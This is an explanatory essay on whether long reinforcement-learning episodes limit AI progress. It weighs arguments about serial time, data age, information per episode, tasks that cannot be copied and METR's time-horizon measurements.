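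However, he added that harder tasks don't always need proportionally longer episodes, because models have been getting better at using their thinking time. OpenAI's o3 thought for longer than o1-preview on some questions, but not radically longer, and he considered it far better. He expects the severity of the problem to depend on the field, and thinks it could be serious in drug discovery.

Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* quotes Brown and calls the slower research cycle a fundamental bottleneck for tasks that last weeks or months, but concludes that the bottlenecks don't seem insurmountable. It gives no specific way around slow experiments, and the trends it cites, in context length and investment, would not make them faster.

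Chengxi Taylor of the London company General Reasoning applies the argument to the training loop in AI Engineer's *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026), a talk she gave with her colleague Ross Taylor. In the company's experience, data up to eight updates old are normally fine. If an episode takes weeks, she argues, the data will exceed that age before the episode finishes, so GPUs will have to sit idle.

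A developer could keep the data within the limit by updating less often. With three-week episodes and a lag of eight, the trainer would update every 2.6 days. The first update couldn't happen until three weeks in, so a 90-day run would have about 27 updates. The generators could stay busy throughout by producing larger batches, but the run would have time for only four feedback cycles, which would be a bigger problem than idle chips.

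Taylor's remedy is to train on unfinished episodes with a value model, and she acknowledges the bias that this adds.

Nathan Lambert gives the cases for optimism and pessimism about training on very long tasks in Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, which he wrote when OpenAI's research agent Deep Research was new. The optimistic case is that algorithms will improve enough to handle very old data and to assign credit across millions of tokens. He expects credit assignment to be harder. He leans slightly towards pessimism, partly because training on such long tasks begins to resemble robotics, where learning a whole task from its final result is not the leading method.

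### Arguments about computation

Other arguments that long episodes will slow progress are about computation rather than time. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much a model can learn from each token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, each token provides up to 16 bits of information at first, and perhaps 3 bits later, when the model can predict most of the text. In reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail grading, a whole episode provides at most one bit, so a model learns at most a millionth of a bit per token from a million-token episode.

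More chips produce more episodes, and so more bits. Running month-long projects one at a time would provide one bit a month, which the writer Steve Newman, quoted by Ord, says would be slow, but 200,000 projects in parallel could provide up to 200,000 bits a month. Extra chips can't, however, provide a second round of projects that builds on the first within the same month.

The amount of information may still be a problem. In the large-cluster example, 54 million pass-or-fail episodes would provide at most 54 million bits, or less than seven megabytes. Ord guesses that reinforcement learning can make a model very good at the tasks it trains on but will improve it less in other areas. He also cautions that the figures are upper limits, that graded scores for partial success could provide more than one bit per episode, and that knowing whether an attempt succeeded may be more valuable than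 knowing the next word of a hastily written comment.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that developers need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times as much compute when the model is used. Developers could afford such increases at first because they started with very little, but he expects the cost to make them impractical soon.

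By 2026, Dwarkesh Patel was asking why AI progress had not slowed as expected, in a question he set for the Dwarkesh Podcast's essay competition, *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*. As he describes the earlier view, a model would have to do days of work before anyone could grade it, so it would get less reward signal per unit of compute. Developers also couldn't immediately repeat the enormous increases in reinforcement learning compute that had produced o1 and o3. Yet progress seemed to be as fast as before, and possibly faster.

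In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, Goedecke suggests that developers may be getting far more out of the same hardware, largely by fixing mistakes such as a reported arithmetic error in the original GPT-4 training run. He also doubts that people can judge progress reliably once models approach human ability. Some recent gains may come from traits other than intelligence, such as persistence, and he speculates that training on longer agent episodes taught models not to give up.

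Another reply, 12 Grams of Carbon's *Why is AI still scaling?*, gives most of the credit to better pretraining, better data and well-designed products such as Claude Code. On this view, pretraining limits what a model can do, and reinforcement learning helps it reach that limit.

Both replies address the argument about compute. Fixing mistakes in the training code would increase learning per chip but wouldn't shorten an eight-hour episode. Better pretraining could also save time, because a more capable starting model needs fewer feedback cycles. If pretraining has produced much of the recent progress, the number of feedback cycles may not have mattered much so far.

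### Tasks that a developer can't copy

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that a task must be easy to grade and also "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many copies of it in parallel from the same starting point. This challenges the test's assumption so far that only the number of chips limits how many episodes a developer can run.

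A thousand agents can work on the same programming task at once, because each can have an identical copy of the software. But Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through the same checkout on its real website. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason why models have improved more slowly at using computers than at programming. Developers can build copies of popular websites, which is laborious now but should become easier as models get better at programming.

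Building a business, winning a court case and running an election campaign are harder to copy. The result may take months or years, and nobody can replay the same election a thousand times to see which decision mattered. If a developer could arrange ten real business projects and each took a year, it would get ten episodes a year however many chips it had. A slightly longer run wouldn't help much either, so Patel concludes that models need to learn more from each experience.

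Some tasks that take months in the real world can still be run quickly, though. General Reasoning's KellyBench test has agents develop prediction models and bet on a whole season of Premier League football. It uses historical data, so an agent doesn't have to wait a year for the results, and many agents can play the same season in parallel. This works because an agent's bets don't affect who wins the matches. An election campaign is meant to affect the result, so a developer would have to simulate how voters respond.

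### The record of task horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time it takes a human professional, that the model completes half of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that frontier models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024, and had reached about 110 minutes with o3. By May 2026, METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is about the longest horizon METR's tasks can measure reliably.

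These estimates have not levelled off, which is evidence that training on long tasks has not yet hit a hard limit. The evidence is weaker for hours-long episodes, because the estimates don't show how long the training episodes were.

A time horizon measures the human labour that a model replaces, not how long the model can work on its own, according to a METR note (2026) by one of the main researchers behind the measurements. Models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve. If a model works ten times as fast as a person, an eight-hour episode equals 80 hours of human work, or two working weeks. A limit that begins with eight-hour episodes would then appear only at time horizons well beyond what METR can currently measure.

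The same point casts doubt on one of Ord's inputs. He guesses that o3 wrote about a million tokens on tasks that take people an hour and a half. At 50 tokens a second, writing that many would take more than five and a half hours, much longer than a person needs. Either o3 wrote much faster or it used far fewer tokens. If it used fewer, the model gets more information per token than he estimates.

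Models may also have learned to do long tasks by training on short ones. Lambert infers from OpenAI's description of Deep Research that training made the model more reliable at individual steps, and that the long behaviour came from prompting it and letting it run. Patel is less confident that training on short tasks carries over to long ones. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that models may get worse when they work with longer contexts than they trained on, though Patel admits he may be reading too much into it.

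If developers had to lengthen episodes in step with the horizon, serial time would run short quickly. The horizon doubles every seven months, so episodes would grow by a factor of about 3.3 a year, while training runs have been getting longer by a factor of about 1.4. The number of feedback cycles would fall by more than half each year, from 270 to about 115 after one year and 49 after two. Faster models would slow this decline, and training on shorter pieces could avoid it.

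A future slowdown in horizon growth could have a cause other than serial time. One contribution to the LessWrong forum discussion *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that the recent acceleration may be a one-time effect of reinforcement learning compute catching up with pretraining compute. If so, growth would return to its earlier pace even with unlimited serial time. A developer could test whether time or compute is the limit by comparing a run with more chips to one with faster episodes. Faster episodes should help more than extra chips if time is the limit, and less if compute is.
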